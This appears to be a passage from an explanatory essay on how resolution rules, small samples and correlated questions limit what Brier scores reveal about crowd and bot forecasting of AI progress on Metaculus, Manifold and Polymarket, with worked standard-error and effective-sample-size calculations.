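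Annulling unclear questions tends to make a platform look more accurate, because it removes some questions that were hard to predict. If unclear questions are resolved anyway, the platform's score partly measures how well traders predicted the judge's decision. Neither approach has an obvious effect on measured bias.

Metaculus users argued that one of the date questions in Dillon's sample should already have resolved. Leaving it open made the crowd seem to expect progress too soon.

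On Manifold, the survey's organisers had trouble deciding what FrontierMath score to credit to o3 under their limit on computing costs. They first estimated 16%, then raised it to 24% after concluding that they had probably mistaken a total cost for a cost per problem. A trader had guessed 5–10%. All three figures describe the same announcement, but each falls in a different range of the original market.

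The later dispute over OpenAI's 32% score for o3-mini mattered less. One trader admitted that Manifold might have to reverse its decision to accept the score, but the official result was above 30% by the end of the year.

Manifold instructs its moderators to correct a resolution when everyone agrees it is wrong, but to leave it alone if it can be defended, even weakly. If a question's creator profits from an ambiguous resolution, the moderators normally give only a warning the first time.

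When an event has only partly happened, Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends resolving the market to a percentage instead of annulling it. This may be fair to traders, but it makes the crowd look more accurate if an analyst uses the percentage as the outcome. If a market resolves to 75%, a 75% forecast gets a perfect Brier score of 0, whereas well-calibrated 75% forecasts average 0.19 on questions that resolve yes or no.

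Polymarket's *Market Clarifications* gives the example of a disputed market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. The rules didn't define "suit", and Polymarket didn't issue a clarification. No comparable dispute over an AI market seems to be well documented on either Polymarket or Kalshi.

The rules of Polymarket's AI markets leave less room for dispute because they specify the leaderboard, its settings and the minute when someone checks it. If the leaderboard is offline, the market stays open until it returns. But Polymarket's *All Precedents* warns that disputes can arise when someone proposes an outcome from preliminary data, and that the proposer often has to know whether the figures are final. A market that relied on a company's first announcement of a benchmark score could easily lead to such a dispute.

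## How much a small, correlated sample can show

The Metaculus crowd scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. It would have received a different score on a different 64, so 0.207 is only an estimate of how well the crowd forecasts such questions. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the number of questions and on how closely their outcomes are related.

### The error bar on an average score

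The standard error is the typical gap between an average score and the score the same forecaster would get over a very large number of similar questions:

Standard error = s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of their individual Brier scores. When n is large, the average follows a bell curve, as *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) notes, so about 95% of the time it is within 1.96 standard errors of its long-run value.

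Metaculus didn't publish the standard deviation of the scores on its 64 questions, but 0.25 is a reasonable guess. A forecast of 15% scores 0.02 if the event doesn't happen and 0.72 if it does, so if the forecast is well calibrated, the standard deviation is 0.25. For a forecast of 30%, it is 0.18. Using 0.25, the standard error is 0.25 ÷ √64, or about 0.03, and the 95% range around the average score of 0.207 runs from about 0.15 to 0.27.

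That range includes 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%. The crowd's lead over that forecast is about 1.4 standard errors, and a crowd with no real advantage would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

The table applies the same spread to other sets of AI questions:

| Set of questions | Number | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus' AI ambiguity series | 7 | 0.094 | ±0.19 |
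| Metaculus, a year before resolution | 13 | 0.069 | ±0.14 |
| Metaculus' narrower AI category | 46 | 0.037 | ±0.07 |
| Metaculus, all AI categories | 64 | 0.031 | ±0.06 |
| Manifold's AI tag | 4,215 | 0.004 | ±0.01 |

The first margin is only a rough guide, because the bell curve is a poor approximation for seven questions. Manifold's margin is tiny, but it was calculated as if all 4,215 markets were independent, and it doesn't account for the filters used to select them.

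### Comparing two forecasts on the same questions

The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182 on the same 64 questions, 0.025 better than the Community Prediction. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.044, so a gap of 0.025 could easily arise by chance.

But both aggregates faced the same questions, and a surprising outcome usually hurts both. An analyst can remove this shared luck by subtracting one score from the other on each question and then averaging the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing language models and gives the standard error as:

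SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) reports some real correlations between forecasts of video game matches. They were 0.59 between its model and an outside benchmark, about 0.7 between the model and a betting market, and 0.944 between two versions of the model. The table applies these values to Metaculus' two aggregates:

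| Correlation between scores | SE of the difference | Lead of 0.025, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pairing) | 0.044 | 0.6 |
| 0.59 | 0.028 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.024 | 1.0 |
| 0.82 | 0.019 | 1.3 |
| 0.944 | 0.010 | 2.4 |

The lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the correlation were above about 0.92. A correlation that high is possible because both aggregates used the same people's forecasts, but the Metaculus reply gives only the averages, and readers would need the scores for each question to check.

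### How many questions a comparison needs

Before comparing two forecasters, an analyst can work out how many questions it would take to detect a given difference:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ d)²

Here d is the true difference in Brier score, and s is now the spread of the paired differences. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding one that exists. With a spread of 0.15, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 440 questions, nearly seven times as many as Metaculus had. With 64 questions, an analyst could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.05 or more.

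*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates that detecting the same difference takes about 350 questions, because it tests only whether a forecaster is better than the market, not whether the forecaster is better or worse. It also explains that the difference between two forecasts' Brier scores would have a spread of exactly 0.15 if the forecasts were 15 percentage points apart on events with a 50% chance of happening.

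A difference of 0.02 in Brier score is a substantial gap in skill. A forecaster who is 15 percentage points away from the true chance on every question will on average score only 0.0225 worse than someone who always states the true chance.

Comparing two forecasters takes fewer questions when their forecasts usually agree. The early comparison of Metaculus and Manifold also used 64 questions, and Metaculus' lead of 0.023 held up in all 100,000 bootstrap samples. This implies that the difference between the platforms' scores had a spread of roughly 0.04 or less across questions. Without pairing scores by question, detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 2,450 questions for each forecaster, assuming a spread of 0.25 in each one's scores.

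*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, published in Metaculus Journal, simulates how often a worse forecaster beats a better one by luck. It compares a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, with rivals whose forecasts contain random noise. One rival was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points but had the better log score in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. A rival with twice as much noise won about 8% of the time. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

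A small sample shows even less when the events are rare, because most of the information comes from the few questions that resolve yes. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, found that it takes a few hundred forecasts of infrequent events to establish that a forecaster has any skill. The same applies to long-range AI questions if few of them resolve yes.

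### Why AI questions move together

All these sample sizes are valid only if each question provides new information, but AI questions often share an answer or a cause. One model release can settle several questions, and a surprise like o3 makes forecasters wrong on several benchmarks at once. One delay can settle a series of questions with monthly deadlines, as GPT-5's did, and one company's win settles every contract in a "best AI model" market.

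One benchmark can also settle several questions, such as Manifold's three on Humanity's Last Exam, which had thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. These three have only four possible combinations of answers, rather than the eight that independent questions would have, because a score above one threshold is also above every lower one. If the traders' prices of 93%, 55% and 18% were the true probabilities, the correlations between pairs of outcomes are 0.13, 0.30 and 0.42, averaging just under 0.3.

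Questions that seem unrelated can still have correlated outcomes. A chip shortage could delay models at several companies, and a better training method could raise scores on many benchmarks. These correlations are probably much weaker than those between questions about different thresholds on one benchmark, but they affect far more pairs of questions.

### The effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

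Effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When n questions fall into groups of m, and any two scores in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions. If Metaculus' 64 questions came in eight groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to 64 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 21 independent questions.

| Correlation within groups | Effective sample size | Standard error of the average score |
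|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 0.041 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.088 |

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI forecasts, but 0.3 is realistic for closely related questions. Miller reports results on a mathematics test with 250 questions, each given in ten languages. Allowing for the repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28.

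The loss can be much greater. *GraphCast* (2022) compares two weather forecasting systems on 730 occasions over a year. Forecasts made close together tend to have similar errors. Correcting for this reduces the 730 comparisons to the equivalent of between 16 and 501 independent ones, depending on what the systems were forecasting and how far ahead.

Adding more questions about the same thing soon adds little information. If the correlation between questions is 0.3, a group of eight is worth 2.6 independent questions and a group of 100 is worth 3.3. A group of any size is worth at most 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.33.

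The correlation in the formula is between scores, which can differ from the correlation between outcomes. If the crowd gives two related events 20% each and both happen, both scores are bad. If it gives one 80% and the other 20% and both happen, one score is good and the other is bad, so the errors partly cancel out. When questions use thresholds on both sides of the expected result, correlation may therefore reduce the effective sample size less than the formula suggests. This doesn't help tests of whether a crowd expects too much or too little progress, because those tests depend on the outcomes themselves.

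### Eleven events where the crowd expected 17.5

Dillon found that 11 of 41 developments happened, whereas the Metaculus crowd expected about 17.5. The 2.5% chance of a result that low assumes that the questions were independent. Correlation would raise that chance, but Dillon didn't calculate by how much.

We can estimate the effect of correlation with a bell curve. A probability of 2.5% corresponds to a result 1.96 standard deviations below the expected number. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total grows by a factor of about 1 + 40ρ. At a correlation of 0.05 this factor is 3, so the result is only 1.96 ÷ √3, or 1.13, standard deviations below the expected number.

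| Correlation between each pair | Standard deviations below expected | Chance of 11 or fewer | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 2.5% | 41 |
| 0.01 | 1.66 | 5% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 1.13 | 13% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 19% | 8 |

A correlation of 0.05 would be almost impossible to notice between two questions, but the effect adds up across the 820 pairs that 41 questions make. If AI progress was a little slower than usual in those months, an unbiased crowd could easily have seen only 11 of the developments happen. The result is very weak evidence that the crowd habitually expected too much.

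Dillon's evidence of overconfidence is stronger. Only two of 16 numerical answers fell between the crowd's quartiles. The chance of so few from a well-calibrated crowd is about 0.2% if the questions are independent, and the same adjustment raises it to about 1.5% at a correlation of 0.05 and 3.5% at 0.1. The correlation may also be lower here, since half the answers showed faster progress than expected and half showed slower progress, so a single change of pace can't explain the misses.

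### Resampling groups and weighting questions

Metaculus' bootstrap resampled individual questions, as if they were independent. An analyst can resample whole groups instead. With eight groups, each new sample is eight groups drawn at random, with repeats allowed, and includes every question in them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the standard remedy for clustered data and uses it for tests that put the same question to a model in several wordings.

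Correlation between questions could change some of Metaculus' results. On questions about numbers and dates, the crowd scored as badly as a flat forecast in fewer than one in a thousand of Metaculus' bootstrap samples. If those questions came in groups of eight with a correlation of 0.3, that share could be as high as 4%. When Metaculus simulated the effect of luck on yes-or-no questions, it also drew each outcome independently, so it probably understated how much the score could vary.

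Resampling questions separately within each source keeps the mix of sources constant, but the error bars will still be too narrow if questions from the same source are related. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) resamples this way, drawing 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets in every sample.

Resampling groups also works poorly when there are only a few of them. With eight groups of equal size, it is simpler to average the scores in each group and calculate the standard error from the eight averages. The 95% margin should then be about 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.96, because eight numbers give only a rough estimate of the spread. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the range around 0.207 would be about 0.08 to 0.34.

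When groups differ in size, the analyst also has to decide how much each should count. Counting each event once is right when its contracts are different ways of asking the same thing. If the contracts carry some separate information, each can get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ). For example, 18 contracts (m) on one event with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 would together count as about three questions.

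Metaculus gives related questions less weight in its tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots. In the last quarter of 2024, some questions were nested, such as whether President Biden would sign more than two, more than three or more than four executive orders. The 280 questions posed only to bots had a total weight of 237.6, about 15% less than the raw count.

### Choosing the analysis in advance

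An analyst who has already seen the outcomes can choose the question grouping, evaluation time, scoring rule and aggregate that give the most striking result. Three evaluation times, two scoring rules and two aggregates make 12 possible tests. If the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level by luck alone. Overlap between the tests reduces that chance but doesn't remove the problem.

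Before it knew the outcomes of the same 2024 tournament, Metaculus described how it would compare the best bots with ten professional forecasters, using weighted scores. The professionals did better, but the bots' score relative to theirs was −8.9, with a 95% range of −18.8 to 1.0, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. Because that range includes both a tie and a gap twice as large as the one observed, the result doesn't show that the bots were almost as good as the professionals.

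The bot also had some luck. It gave Nvidia a 3% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024, apparently because it used a value of $1.2 trillion for the company instead of $3.6 trillion. The professionals gave it 72%. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot gained 124 points on them. If that question had full weight, it improved the bot's average by about 1.3 points.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 forecasters against market prices on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI and human forecasts on many subjects. Only two appeared better than the market at the 5% significance level, and neither result remained significant after a correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two still deserve attention because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

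One of the two was the median of a group of superforecasters. On 57 resolved questions, its Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's, with a 95% range of 0.0016 to 0.0354. Dominus calculated this range by resampling individual questions. The range would include zero if the standard error were about 10% larger, as it could be if the questions came in pairs with a correlation of only 0.2.

### Pooling questions from different years

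Combining questions from several years helps more than adding questions from the same year if the correlation comes from the pace of AI progress at the time. For example, if every pair of outcomes among Manifold's 4,215 AI markets had a correlation of 0.05, the markets would provide about as much information in a test for bias as 20 independent ones. The true average correlation is probably much lower, since the AI tag covers many subjects, but opening another thousand markets in the same months would still add little.

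The disadvantage of pooling periods is that they may differ too much for an average to be meaningful. If a crowd's probabilities were ten points too high before reasoning models appeared and ten points too low afterwards, a record with equal numbers of questions from each period would show no bias, although the crowd was biased in both. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, as Metaculus users may have done after the surprise on the MATH benchmark in 2022, so older questions can make today's crowd look worse than it is.

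An analyst can report each year separately and check whether the errors are in the same direction. But five years provide only five yearly averages, and a 95% margin of error based on five numbers is about 2.8 standard errors. If the bias varied from year to year with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the average bias would have to exceed about 12 points before the analyst could distinguish it from zero.
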